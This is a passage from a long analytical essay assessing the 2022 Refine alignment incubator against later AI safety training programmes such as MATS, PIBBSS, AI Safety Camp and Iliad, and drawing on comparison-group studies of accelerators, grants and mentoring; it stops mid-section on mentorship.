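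The non-profit changed its name to Resolution after two weeks because a friend had just launched a company called Sequent, as Irving explained in *We're changing our name*. It then received a grant from Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million was given outright and $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. The total is more than a thousand times what Timaeus started with. Resolution had merged with Timaeus and was approaching 30 staff when Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* advertised for someone to run Resolution's operations.

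The founders' reasons for merging were only partly favourable to Timaeus's approach. Resolution argued that no existing theory non-profit had yet changed how developers train the largest models. Singular learning theory might show when to intervene in a model's training, but it could not show what behaviour to aim for. The founders hoped to learn that from work on supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. They also planned to have language models do much of the mathematics and run the experiments, which reflects a very different view of such models from Leake's in 2023.

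Gietelink Oldenziel is not listed among Resolution's founding team. His posts from 2024 onwards are largely about bringing researchers together, through the ILIAD conference on theoretical alignment, its successor, and a 2025 meeting on agent foundations at Carnegie Mellon University. Wentworth, another of Refine's reviewers, later cited ILIAD as one of the few places where alignment research was going in the right direction. In 2022, Refine had planned to collect outside judgements of this kind, but about research agendas rather than conferences.

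Resolution has since added a team to work on agent foundations, which is also Orthogonal's subject. The team plans to study concepts, trust and the basis of game theory. In the team's announcement, the author thought the work was unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrived soon, and gave higher priority to delaying superintelligence.

### How much was Refine's doing

Refine's influence is easiest to trace in QACI. Leake wrote her August 2022 proposal for the programme's first blog post day, and a reader commented on it, pointing her to Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism. Two months later, her first description of QACI suggested that the AI might use the same theory to reason about what the user would have answered, so the comment may have shaped the idea.

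Each of these steps could have happened without an incubator. Anyone can post on LessWrong, and Leake may already have known Kosoy's work. Still, Shimi had built Refine to give newcomers deadlines and critics, and he hoped it would help them in this way. Orthogonal's announcement also cited Conjecture's policy on sharing sensitive research as a sensible precedent, so contact with the company had some influence on how Leake meant to run her own organisation.

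The case for crediting Refine with Timaeus is much weaker. Planning for Timaeus began in June 2023, more than seven months after the cohort finished, and most of the people behind it had not been at Refine. Its mathematics came from Watanabe. Hoogland said that something like the developmental interpretability agenda would probably have emerged anyway, and credited MATS with bringing it forward by more than a year. His statement has the same weakness as Refine's leaving survey, but he helped lead the work and named a programme and an amount of time, and no comparable statement exists for Refine.

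Gietelink Oldenziel may still have brought something from Refine to Timaeus. He had valued being around people at Conjecture's office who wanted to read his work, and much of his later work involved putting researchers in touch with each other. If Refine's effect on him was mainly social, it would be almost impossible to separate from the effect of living among alignment researchers for three months.

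Selection also makes Refine's effect hard to judge. Shimi chose people for resourcefulness, and some were already working on alignment. People like that often start organisations. Someone would have to follow the applicants Shimi nearly accepted to find out how many participants would have done so without Refine.

### What Shimi chose instead

Shimi gave up Refine to spend more time on his epistemology team at Conjecture. The company's research then turned towards "cognitive emulation", the attempt to build AI systems that reason in steps people can follow. This work is closer to engineering than to the history and philosophy of science, where Shimi had hoped to find guidance.

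Shimi argued against training newcomers partly on the grounds that time was short. By Wentworth's guess of five years, someone who started in 2022 would reach useful work in 2027. In 2026 the founders of Resolution thought superintelligence might be only a few years away. If they were right, newcomers trained in later Refine cohorts might have had little time to contribute, which supports Shimi's decision.

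Other parts of Resolution's launch post count against it. Its founders said a shortage of experienced researchers was one reason funders were not spending their money well. They did not plan to hire people who still needed much mentoring, and worried that recruiting senior researchers would leave fewer opportunities for beginners. They also expected new ideas to become more valuable as AI systems took over more of the routine research, and asked how the field could support young researchers with agendas of their own. Refine had tried to do that, and people who began in 2022 would have had about four years of experience by the time of the post.

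Neither consideration shows that a second cohort would have been worth Shimi's time, but they do show that the gap he left persisted. He had believed that other programmes were filling most of it, yet four years later an organisation with $160 million still had not found a way to fill it.

### Scoring the cohort again

Shimi's target was a researcher with a radically different agenda of their own. Anyone applying that target in 2026 has to decide how different the agenda must be, whether it can be shared with others, and whether Refine must have caused it. The table applies five criteria to Leake and Gietelink Oldenziel. It does not score Linda Linsefors, Paul Bricman and Chin Ze Shen, so the totals after the first row are minimums.

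| Criterion | Leake | Gietelink Oldenziel | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had a radically different agenda by the end of the programme, in Shimi's judgement | No | No | 0 of 5 |
| Has since led a distinct agenda of their own, even if it builds on established ideas | Yes, QACI | No, others led the research at Timaeus | At least 1 |
| Helped to establish an approach that was new to alignment | Yes, QACI | Yes, developmental interpretability | At least 2 |
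| Helped to establish a new approach that a large organisation then took up | No | Yes, through Resolution | At least 1 |
| Helped to establish a new approach that would probably not exist without Refine | Possibly | No | 0 or more |

One participant succeeds on the second criterion and a different one on the fourth. Leake has an agenda that is clearly her own but has attracted little outside investment. Gietelink Oldenziel contributed, along with others, to one that attracted a great deal. Shimi cared about variety, so he would presumably have found Leake's case more interesting. A funder who wanted results from the field as a whole might prefer Gietelink Oldenziel's.

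Leake had already published QACI when Shimi announced his score in November 2022, and he still found no radically different agenda in the cohort. Counting her as a success therefore means either disagreeing with his judgement of the idea or crediting the work she did on it afterwards. Readers will side with Shimi if they see QACI as a version of HCH, but not if they think that pointing an AI at a person in its past changes the problem. By the same strict standard, though, some of the researchers Shimi took as models would be hard to count. Kosoy and Christiano both built on earlier work in mathematics and computer science, and people recognised their agendas as distinct only after they had developed them for years.

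For Gietelink Oldenziel, the later evidence does change the assessment. In November 2022 Timaeus did not exist, and singular learning theory was not an established approach to alignment. If the target is for former participants to work on approaches that the field lacked when they started, he met it within a year. He did not meet the stricter target of an approach that nobody else is pursuing, because several colleagues were pursuing the same one from the day Timaeus opened.

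Even the most generous of these counts is weak evidence of how often such a programme succeeds. If exactly two of the five participants had succeeded, a 90 per cent confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about 8 to 81 per cent. Shimi's zero out of five was compatible with a rate of up to about 45 per cent. The choice of criterion moves the count from zero to two, but with only five participants, both counts are consistent with a programme in which one participant in five becomes an original researcher.

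## What other training programmes report

Shimi had no figures from other programmes to compare with his score of zero out of five. Organisers have since published many, but most are counts of jobs, papers and new organisations, which are hard to compare with Refine's target of new research agendas.

The four programmes below each changed a different part of Refine's method.

| Programme | Main selection criterion | Length | Guidance | Stated aim |
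|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refine (2022) | Resourcefulness and unusual ideas | 3 months | One generalist mentor | Researchers with radically different agendas |
| MATS | Fit with a mentor's research | 12 weeks, with a possible 6 to 12 more months | Established researchers and a research manager | Getting talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible |
| PIBBSS | Expertise in another science | 3 months | An AI safety mentor for each fellow | Research that connects other sciences with AI safety |
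| AI Safety Camp | Interest in AI safety | A few weeks | A mentor for each project team | Introducing new people to AI safety research |
| Iliad | Mathematical strength | 1 month of teaching, then 3 months of research | Specialist teachers, then a mentor | Applied mathematics for alignment, and eventually new research bets |

### MATS

MATS accepted 63 of 429 applicants (15 per cent) for its winter 2023–24 programme. The organisers first chose about twenty mentors, then let them pick participants, because they thought mentors were the best judges of who could contribute to their projects. One mentor accepted 2.6 per cent of applicants and another 33 per cent.

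Any variety in MATS therefore depends mostly on which mentors the organisers invite. They wanted a "diverse portfolio of research bets", and asked of each mentor they considered whether the agenda might start a new paradigm if the field turned out to need one. They also gave less weight to mentors who already had plenty of students. Even so, 52 per cent of final presentations were about interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, and the organisers planned to reduce its share. MATS looked for different ideas among people who already had agendas, whereas Shimi had hoped to get them from newcomers.

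At the end of the winter programme, mentors assessed 56 participants. They thought that within a year 77 per cent could publish a first-author paper at a top conference, 41 per cent could get a job offer from a safety team at an AI lab, and 16 per cent (nine people) could found a new AI safety research organisation. The mentors had chosen the participants themselves and were forecasting what they could do. Someone able to found an organisation may prefer to take a job, and a new organisation may work on an existing agenda.

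Thirty-six participants stayed on for an extension. MATS reports that five months after the extension, 61 per cent were working on AI safety full time, 17 per cent had not found a job, and one had co-founded a new venture. The follow-up covers only part of the cohort and less than a year, so it cannot test the mentors' forecast.

By August 2026, MATS had 631 alumni. It reported that 75 per cent of those who graduated before 2026 were working in AI safety or security, that 10 per cent had co-founded active start-ups in the field, and that alumni had started more than 30 initiatives. A few months earlier, it had reported that 80 per cent of those who graduated before 2025 were working in AI safety or security. The drop does not necessarily mean that the programme has become less effective, because the later figure includes more recent graduates, who have had less time to find a position.

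MATS has also become much harder to enter. About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in summer 2026, according to an analysis of MATS's selection process. For the experimental research track, a language model graded each application. Research skills made up half of the total score, technical ability 35 per cent and soft skills 15 per cent. The formula multiplied the research score by 1 if the applicant's experience directly matched the projects they wanted, by 0.85 if it was closely related, and by 0.6 if it was distantly related.

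Suppose two applicants both score 8 out of 10 on everything, but one has worked on similar projects and the other is a linguist whose research is far from them. The first gets a total of 8, and the linguist gets 0.5 × 8 × 0.6 + 0.35 × 8 + 0.15 × 8 = 6.4. Marking down distant research makes sense if the aim is to find people who can quickly help with a mentor's project. Shimi wanted almost the opposite, and regretted that his advertising would never have reached a linguist.

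### PIBBSS

PIBBSS, now Principles of Intelligence, does look for people like the linguist. Its fellows bring a discipline whose methods other scientists have already tested, whereas Refine's participants were supposed to have unusual ways of thinking. A mentor provides the knowledge of AI safety. The fellowship takes about 20 people. Principles of Intelligence also supports established researchers for 6 to 12 months, at $6,000 to $10,000 a month, so a fellow with a promising idea at the end of the summer can apply to the same organisation for more time. Refine could only help its participants apply to other funders.

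Much of what outsiders have said about the results is opinion. Wentworth, one of Refine's reviewers, thought PIBBSS had the most competent participants of the programmes he knew, even though it paid less than several others. He judged this mainly by how smart they seemed when he talked to them or watched their presentations. He suggested that difficult theoretical problems attract stronger people.

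In *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*, Kidd wrote that PIBBSS had 12 fellows in its latest cohort and MATS had 90. The 12 oldest MATS participants had a median age of 35, and he bet that a smaller MATS that selected for age would be older on average than PIBBSS. Several people had taken part in both programmes.

Wentworth favours the kind of theory that PIBBSS supports, which may have influenced his impression. Even if he was right, the difference would show that PIBBSS attracts able people, not that it makes them better researchers. Kidd still gave PIBBSS $25,000 from the money he distributes on Manifund. He described its work as mainly "blue sky" research, some of which was unlikely to succeed but might matter a great deal if alignment turned out to be harder than he expected.

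### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp forms teams around a mentor's project, and the teams write up their findings after a few weeks. The 2024 edition had 130 participants on 26 projects, but the organisers, including Linda Linsefors, who had been in the Refine cohort, warned that it might be the last because they were running out of money. The organisers commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to assess what the camp had achieved.

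Arb surveyed former participants and also traced the careers of 101 people from the fourth to sixth camps, whether or not they had answered the survey. Arb then judged whether those who did more AI safety research after the camp than before would have done so anyway. It estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of participants became researchers because of the camp.

Arb assumed 100 participants a year and an annual budget of $60,000 to $300,000. The cost of each new researcher is the budget divided by the number of new researchers:

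- With the smaller budget and a 10 per cent rate, it is $60,000 / 10 = $6,000.
- With the larger budget and a 5 per cent rate, it is $300,000 / 5 = $60,000.

Most of this tenfold range comes from the budget, which the organisers know, rather than from uncertainty about how many people the camp helped. The rate is still a judgement about what attendees would otherwise have done, made without a comparison group.

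Arb was also not entirely independent. Its two directors had attended the camp and had friends in its community. A third person carried out the investigation, but Arb invited the directors and the camp's organisers to comment before publication. One of the directors, Gavin Leech, was among the five survey respondents who said that the camp had been pivotal to their move into AI safety, and Arb presented him as a typical example. He was then studying for a doctorate in AI at Bristol. Lucius Bushnaq, whom Arb considered the most impactful of the five, worked at Apollo Research, which MATS alumni had founded.

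These are good outcomes for a cheap programme, but neither is evidence of a new agenda. Arb set out to count new researchers, whether they joined an existing project or started an original one. The camp has survived its shortage of money. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (2026) included its projects in a December review of what four fellowships offer.

### Iliad

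Iliad is an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in alignment. It runs the conference series that Gietelink Oldenziel has helped to organise. It also ran a six-week research residency in London with PIBBSS for mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists. In 2026 it replaced the residency with two programmes, described in *Announcing: Iliad Intensive + Iliad Fellowship*. The Intensive is a month-long course, and the Fellowship then supports three months of individual research with a mentor. Students who do very well in the Intensive have a route into the Fellowship.

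The April Intensive consisted of 20 one-day modules, each with about six and a half hours of learning. Iliad grouped the modules into clusters on alignment, learning, interpretability, agency, and safety guarantees. Students spent one day on singular learning theory, the mathematics behind Timaeus's research, and another on agent foundations, which Tamsin Leake's organisation works on. About 15 researchers wrote the material. Students attended lectures, read papers, solved mathematical exercises and wrote code, often in pairs.

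The organisers mainly look for mathematical expertise, usually from a degree in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science. They also consider research experience, general competence and motivation. In April they took 16 of 40 applicants. One undergraduate had taken courses in calculus and probability and taught themselves linear algebra and real analysis. An organiser told them that they would probably have got in. For the autumn programmes, Iliad said it would select on "estimated mathematical strength".

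This design keeps several of Refine's assumptions. The organisers hope to incubate new alignment research bets like Timaeus and Simplex, so they share Shimi's belief that the field needs new approaches. They also don't require applicants to know much about alignment, and they bring participants together in person.

However, the Iliad organisers disagree with Shimi about mathematics. He thought that much good conceptual work needed only basic mathematics, while they treat mathematical ability as the best sign of promise. They also give students a broad view of current research before expecting original work. Shimi kept such teaching short in Refine but wanted more of it by his post-mortem, so Iliad's course is closer to the second version of Refine, which he never ran.

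Specialists teach their own subjects at Iliad, and fellows then have mentors for their research, so the programme also does not depend on one generalist mentor. The organisers expect "substantial research outputs" from the three months, which are easier to produce than a radically different agenda. They treat incubating research bets as a separate ambition, so a fellow who proves a useful theorem about an established problem does not count as a failure.

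Selecting for mathematics also gives participants feedback that does not depend on a mentor, since a mathematician can often discover alone that a proof fails. But if a fellow proves that any AI system with a certain kind of goal will let people switch it off, somebody still has to judge, by means other than mathematics, whether any real system would have such a goal.

A possible drawback is that sixteen people with similar degrees who have just studied the same 20 subjects could easily produce similar ideas, as Wentworth would expect. It is too early to tell whether this has happened, since the second Fellowship ended on 4 December 2026.

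### New agendas and placements

The headline figures for these programmes do not separate people who started new agendas from people who joined existing ones. MATS has the most data, which allows at least a rough estimate. According to MATS, its alumni founded organisations including Apollo Research, Timaeus, Simplex, Leap Labs, Theorem and Workshop Labs. Of these, Iliad names Timaeus and Simplex as models for new research bets. Simplex studies how neural networks represent their beliefs about the world. Gietelink Oldenziel had found one of its founders, Adam Shai, the easiest person to write with in 2022.

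MATS has produced about one new agenda for every 300 alumni if only Timaeus and Simplex count, or about one for every 20 if all of the 30 or so initiatives count. The strict count is probably too low, because people can also develop new agendas inside universities and companies. The generous count includes initiatives that recruit people or apply existing methods. Many alumni graduated recently, and an agenda can take years to develop.

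Refine can be compared with MATS more directly on founders. Two of Refine's five participants, Leake and Gietelink Oldenziel, helped to start research organisations, compared with 10 per cent of MATS alumni. If Refine's participants had each had a 10 per cent chance, the probability of two or more founders among the five would have been

1 − 0.9⁵ − 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.08

A difference this large would therefore be fairly unlikely to arise by chance. But Shimi selected people for the qualities that investors look for in founders, and his participants have had four years to start something. MATS also counts only start-ups that are still active. The choice of measure favours Refine too, because anyone making this comparison now already knows that two participants became founders. The comparison is still evidence against the idea that Refine did much worse than MATS at everything.

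Some founders credit MATS with the existence of their organisations. Marius Hobbhahn said that Apollo Research would not exist without it. According to MATS, 16 of about 80 respondents to a 2024 survey reported an important outcome besides jobs and publications, and several had started organisations to pursue a particular research agenda. Statements like these are the best evidence that the programme sometimes leads to new agendas, but they cannot show how often.

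In a later survey about MATS, from 2025, 32 respondents said the programme had improved their research or technical skills, 30 that it had strengthened their CV, 24 that it had given them professional connections, and 21 that it had given them a reference from their mentor. Skills were the most common answer, but the other three were mentioned 75 times in total. A good CV and a reference are most useful to someone applying for a job and matter less to someone working out an original idea, though a founder also needs contacts and money.

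MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Some said that three-month projects were often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. Shimi had judged the independence of his Refine cohort after three months.

### The 2026 audit

Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety, audited 17 training programmes in 2026, including MATS, PIBBSS and AI Safety Camp. She estimated that funders had spent at least $70 million on such programmes. None had published a comparison of its participants with rejected applicants or any other group. Two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results, one gave a full cost per outcome, and none had specified its measures of success before a cohort began.

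She found that the best-funded programmes tended to publish the fewest details. AI Safety Camp, one of the least funded, was the only one that had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. BlueDot Impact, which runs the course once called AGI Safety Fundamentals, had raised $35 million. It advertised that 25 per cent of its graduates found impactful roles within six months, but did not define an impactful role or explain how it got the figure.

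Thomas-Walters argued that a placement adds to the field only if the person would not have got there without the programme and the employer would not have found somebody equally good. On the first condition, 24 per cent of participants in MATS's winter 2023–24 survey said that they would otherwise have done independent alignment research without a mentor, and 13 per cent said that they would have done alignment research with one. In a survey of MATS alumni, 30 per cent said that they would have attended without a stipend. Thomas-Walters thought that people this motivated would probably have entered the field anyway.

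Kidd, who became MATS's chief executive in 2026, replied that her comparison of rich and poor programmes involved a selection effect. He believed AI Safety Camp had commissioned its assessment because it was struggling to raise money, while better-funded programmes had less reason to commission one. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, had also investigated MATS in detail several times without publishing the results. Kidd thought the funder's staff might judge AI safety work better than outside evaluators, though he agreed that a capable independent team would be preferable.

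He also said that MATS mainly tries to speed up careers and deliberately selects people who would probably do well elsewhere. In its 2024 survey, 10 per cent of alumni said the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14 per cent said by one to six months. Speed is a reasonable aim if powerful AI may arrive soon. As Thomas-Walters pointed out, a comparison with rejected applicants could measure the speed-up, because the date of someone's first job in the field is easy to observe.

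Several readers wanted MATS to choose some participants at random from its best applicants. Kidd objected that this could waste the time of the most valuable mentors, who volunteer and insist on choosing whom they work with. He added that important results usually take 6 to 18 months to appear, which he considered a long wait when the field might have only a few years. These are real drawbacks, but they don't apply to a study of people whom MATS has already accepted or rejected, which Thomas-Walters had proposed. The audit immediately prompted ML4Good, a programme outside the 17, to publish an impact assessment that it had previously shown only to a funder. ML4Good also said that it would try to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

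Even the study that Thomas-Walters proposed would miss what Shimi cared about. Its main measure was whether someone worked full time on AI safety 18 months after the decision on their application, and its second was publications. It would count a person who joined a company's existing safety team as a success, but might not count someone who spent those months alone on an original idea.

A reader who had worked for ML4Good argued that comparing people who only just got in with people who only just missed out would reveal little about the participants who matter most. He expected the best three people in a course of 15 to achieve more than the other 12 combined. Thomas-Walters answered that the best applicants were also the most likely to succeed without help. New agendas are so rare that they probably come from a few exceptional people, and nobody has measured how much a programme helps such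 people.

### The dispute over what MATS should support

In May 2024, MATS's *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* divided researchers into three types. Iterators run experiments on established agendas, Connectors develop new conceptual approaches, and Amplifiers manage people and projects. Most employers wanted Iterators. Developing Connectors took years of study and debate. Funders of independent researchers told MATS that they had plenty of talented applicants but would prefer more proposals on a few promising directions to many speculative new ones.

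Benson-Tilsen, who had thought Refine far too short, objected to the word "needs". He believed the most useful thing a newcomer could contribute was an idea outside the current paradigm, whether or not anyone was hiring for it. Kidd replied that the report described existing jobs and grants, not the ones that ought to exist.

In the comments on the LessWrong version, *Talent Needs in Technical AI Safety*, Benson-Tilsen went further. He wanted funders to give much more money to talented newcomers working independently on the core problems, even if they had to take a lot of it from established research, which he thought concentrated on whatever was easiest to study. Another commenter replied that important discoveries often begin with a simple experiment that gives a surprising result. This commenter supported funding outsiders if money were unlimited, but wasn't sure about it in practice.

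Joe Collman agreed with Benson-Tilsen. He imagined a field with 10,000 researchers in one popular area and 10 in a neglected one. Nearly all the jobs, money and ideas for further projects would be in the popular area, and most researchers would call it the most promising. A programme that trained people for the available jobs would then make the imbalance worse, even if the neglected area mattered more. Collman thought MATS should try to influence funders as well as respond to them, though he did not think it should become Refine.

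Kidd wrote that even if he had far more money to give away, he would still have doubts about giving newcomers long stipends without mentors or feedback. He added that recipients might also lack research support and access to the most advanced AI models. Shimi would have agreed about the need for feedback. Benson-Tilsen was more worried that mentors and employers would push people back towards conventional work.

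Refine does not settle this disagreement. It gave participants a mentor and regular feedback but only three months, so it tested neither Benson-Tilsen's long period of freedom nor Kidd's combination of time and support. Leake and Gietelink Oldenziel did their best-known work after the programme, when they had more time and had found colleagues.

Kidd later partly agreed with his critics. He still defended the value of mentors, but wrote that participants should not have to produce competitive grant applications so early in their careers. He wanted some of them to have one or two years to explore different directions without a six-month grant deadline. By late 2025, other people in the field had also become more interested in new agendas. Most of the technical organisations that MATS interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems took over more of the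 routine experiments. MATS concluded that training people to set agendas might be more valuable than training them to work on existing ones.

In August 2026, MATS opened applications for a Residency that lasts 6 to 24 months and will take up to 30 people a year. One of its three tracks, Incubation, is for people who want to found a new research agenda or an organisation to pursue one. MATS tells applicants who want to join or extend an existing agenda not to apply for that track. Of these programmes, Incubation comes closest to Shimi's target, and it can last up to eight times as long as Refine did.

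The Residency addresses Kidd's objection by combining time with support, but it only partly addresses Benson-Tilsen's. It is for experienced researchers with a substantial body of work, which MATS says need not be published. Benson-Tilsen most wanted to fund talented newcomers with no track record, and they would have to gain experience somewhere else first. MATS plans to make its first offers in late December 2026. The first residents will start in early 2027, and those who stay for the full two years will finish in 2029.

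## What studies with comparison groups show about selecting and training researchers

AI safety programmes have not published results for comparison groups, so the best evidence on Refine's assumptions comes mostly from other fields. Economists and sociologists have compared company founders, biologists, chemists and physicists who got a grant, a place on a programme or a particular mentor with similar people who did not. Success is easier to measure in these fields than in conceptual research.

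### Recognising promise early

Refine depended on Shimi recognising, from an application and a work task, who could become an original researcher. One senior AI safety researcher has checked how well their own early judgements of new researchers held up. Lawrence Chan, then at the Alignment Research Center, published the results in *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023) without naming the researcher.

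The researcher listed 60 people they had met before 2021 who were junior at the time and already motivated by AI safety. They rated each person on a ten-point scale for how promising the person had seemed when they met and how promising the person seemed now. The average change was 0.05, so the researcher had been neither too generous nor too harsh overall. But the changes had a standard deviation of 1.37, which is large when most ratings fell between 5 and 8.

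If the early and late ratings have the same standard deviation *s*, the correlation between them is

r = 1 − 1.37² / (2s²)

The post does not report *s*, but a value between 1 and 1.5 is plausible for ratings mostly between 5 and 8. That would put the correlation between 0.06 and 0.58, making the first impressions anywhere from almost useless to moderately informative. The two people the researcher now rates highest had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

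The researcher reconstructed the early ratings from memory. Knowing how someone turned out probably pulled the remembered rating towards the later one, which would make first impressions look more accurate than they were. The later ratings are also opinions, often formed after some searching online, so part of the apparent error may come from them.

Beth Barnes, who ran the evaluations project at the Alignment Research Center, told Chan that she had felt very uncertain about most hiring decisions, even after extended work trials. She wanted to know how fast someone would improve, but a trial gives little evidence of that. Performance also depended on whether the person worked from the office and how much attention she had given them.

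These judgements were mainly about whether someone would do well in an existing organisation. Shimi was looking for a rarer quality that the field has no agreed way to test for, so his selection was probably even less reliable. If organisers can't rank applicants accurately, they may do better to admit more people and see what they produce than to put more effort into choosing the right five.

### Money, desks and teaching

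Shimi modelled Refine on start-up incubators. Start-Up Chile, a government incubator, gives new companies about $40,000 and shared office space for six months. In *The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance*, Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee (2017) followed applicants to seven of its cohorts. Participants were 5.6 per cent more likely than other applicants to raise money afterwards. This is weak evidence that the programme helped, because judges had picked the participants for looking better than the other applicants.

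To get round this, Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee used regression discontinuity, which compares applicants just above and just below a cut-off. Suppose a programme has 100 places. The judges could easily have ranked the 95th and 105th applicants the other way round, so the two are probably about equally good. If 12 of the 40 applicants just above the line later raise money (30 per cent) and 8 of the 40 just below it do (20 per cent), the programme seems to have increased the chance of raising money by 10 percentage points.

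In practice some winners decline their places and lower-ranked applicants take them. Suppose 70 per cent of applicants just above the line take part, and 20 per cent of those just below. The line then determined whether only half of the applicants near it took part. If that half accounts for the whole 10-point difference, the effect on them was 10 / 0.5 = 20 points. Economists call this version "fuzzy". Both versions fail if applicants can manipulate their position, and both measure the effect only on people near the line.

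Start-Up Chile selected participants using two cutoffs. About 100 applicants in each round got money and office space. Two months later, participants could pitch for a place in an entrepreneurship school, with an informal pass mark of 3.6.

| | Money and office space | Adding the school |
|---|---|---|
| People compared | 3,258 applicants, of whom 616 took part | 276 who pitched, of whom 59 got in |
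| Jump in participation at the line | About 17 points | About 52 points |
| Detectable effect on fundraising and staff | None | Large |
| Detectable effect on survival | None | None |

At the school, founders met with staff, other founders and industry experts for half an hour each month to set their own goals and report on them. They also met prominent visitors, and the programme advertised their companies. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee estimated that the school raised the average company's later funding from about $37,000 to $112,000 and its staff from 0.9 to 1.8 people.

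The finding that money and a desk had no effect is less certain than it seems. Ranking above the line raised the chance of taking part by only 17 percentage points, so the method multiplies any accidental difference between applicants on either side of the line by about six, compared with about two for the school. The school's results rest on 59 companies, and two of the six main results lose statistical significance if a single company is left out. Investors may have responded to the advertising rather than to anything the founders learned. Leatherbee sat on the programme's advisory board during the research.

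Refine offered its participants money, workspace and far more mentoring than the school did, so the Chilean result is mildly encouraging for its design. Regular meetings about self-set goals could help researchers as much as founders. Expert advice is harder to transfer, since nobody yet knows which alignment agendas work. The school's largest effect was also on fundraising, and a newcomer to alignment can get better at winning grants without having a better idea.

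Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee also found that, after accounting for whether a company's pitch score was above or below 3.6, the exact score did almost nothing to predict how the company would do. The judges could not rank these companies reliably, even though judges of start-ups have clear measures of success to learn from.

### Time to fail

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers advised him to drop the third, which aimed to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into it, although failure would have ended his funding, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the technique. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) asked in *Incentives and Creativity* whether scientists take more such risks when their funder tolerates failure.

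One study compared the NIH with the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American funder. A typical NIH grant pays for a defined project for three to five years, and renewal depends on results. The Howard Hughes institute funds a person, not a project, for five years at a time and usually renews at least once. Its scientists can drop a failing idea without asking anyone. They get detailed feedback, the first review is lenient, and those who lose the appointment keep some funding for two more years.

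The economists studied 73 scientists appointed between 1993 and 1995 and followed them until 2006, according to MIT News. They compared the appointees with NIH-funded scientists in the same subfields who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers, giving more weight to those who most resembled the appointees. The Howard Hughes scientists published 39 per cent more papers and 96 per cent more papers in the most-cited 1 per cent. They also moved into newer topics after their appointment.

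The increase in successes and the change of topics are better evidence of risk-taking than the failures, which Azoulay and colleagues also cited. The Howard Hughes scientists published 35 per cent more papers that did worse than anything they had written before the appointment. But they also published 39 per cent more papers overall, so about that many more failures should be expected anyway. Per paper, their failure rate hardly changed, while their rate of top papers rose by about 40 per cent.

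The study had no cut-off to use, so the institute may simply have recognised talent that the economists could not measure. Its scientists also gained money and prestige along with the longer horizon. Most importantly for Refine, they were already independent researchers with a track record, so the study doesn't show whether a beginner would use five years of freedom well.

Azoulay described the condition for taking risks: "The researcher has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished." Refine met this condition for only three months, and then participants had to apply for grants or jobs with whatever they had. That gave them a reason to settle on an idea that funders would recognise, the opposite of what Shimi wanted.

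The study also doesn't show whether newcomers given years of freedom, as Benson-Tilsen wanted, would need mentors and feedback too. Howard Hughes scientists had both freedom and feedback, and nobody has measured their effects separately.

### What being chosen does by itself

Selection can change a researcher's career even if the winner learns nothing from the prize. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared the lowest-ranked winners of €250,000 Dutch grants for scientists who had recently finished their doctorates with the highest-ranked applicants who were rejected.

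| Later outcome | Narrow winners | Narrow losers |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 59% | 40% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 26% | 10% |
| Had become a full professor by 2018 | 28% | 19% |

Winning did not produce a jump in publications or citations, but winners received about €180,000 more in later grants over eight years, partly because losers applied less often. If the narrow losers had applied as often as the winners, with their own success rate of one in four, about 15 per cent of them would have won a mid-career grant instead of 10. By this and similar calculations, discouragement accounts for between a third and a half of the gap. Bol and colleagues attributed the rest mainly to reviewers who favoured people with an earlier award.

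Narrowly missing a grant may help the scientists who carry on. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared 623 junior scientists who narrowly missed an NIH grant with 561 who narrowly won one. A near miss raised the chance of disappearing from the NIH system within ten years by about 13 percentage points. Among those who remained, 16.1 per cent of the near-miss group's papers over the next five years were among the most-cited 5 per cent in their field, compared with 13.3 per cent of the winners'.

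The losers could do better without anybody improving if more of their weaker scientists left. Suppose each group has 50 strong scientists, who have hits with 20 per cent of their papers, and 50 weaker ones, who have hits with 10 per cent. Both groups average 15 per cent. If 20 of the weaker losers leave, the remaining losers average about 16 per cent. Wang and colleagues tested this explanation by removing weak performers from the winners until equal shares of both groups remained. The losers still did better, so the researchers concluded that the setback itself had probably helped.

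Newer work has weakened both results. *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* repeated the two analyses on 109,624 applications to six funders in Europe and North America. Near the cut-off, 20 per cent of early winners and 18 per cent of early losers went on to win a later grant, a far smaller gap than the Dutch one. Early winners had this advantage because they applied again more often; reviewers did not score them any higher.

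The evidence that failure helps was weaker. Losers who reapplied had more highly cited work, but the difference vanished when the researchers included losers near the funding line who never reapplied. They suspected that only losers with strong records had reapplied. A reviewer of the paper read its supplementary figures as showing the effect at just one of the six funders, the Austrian Science Fund.

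Rejection discourages some people in AI safety too. Chan had met people who gave up on the field after MATS rejected them. Comparing Refine's participants with the applicants Shimi turned down would therefore mix the good the programme did with the harm done by rejection, and make the programme look more valuable to the field than it was. The label of having been selected might also matter more in conceptual alignment than in Dutch science, since funders there have few publications to judge newcomers by and may rely on who selected them before.

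### Mentors and independence

Shimi kept established researchers away from his participants because he thought newcomers absorbed their mentors' assumptions. *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) used the records of 37,157 scientists in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics to examine whether mentors shape their students.

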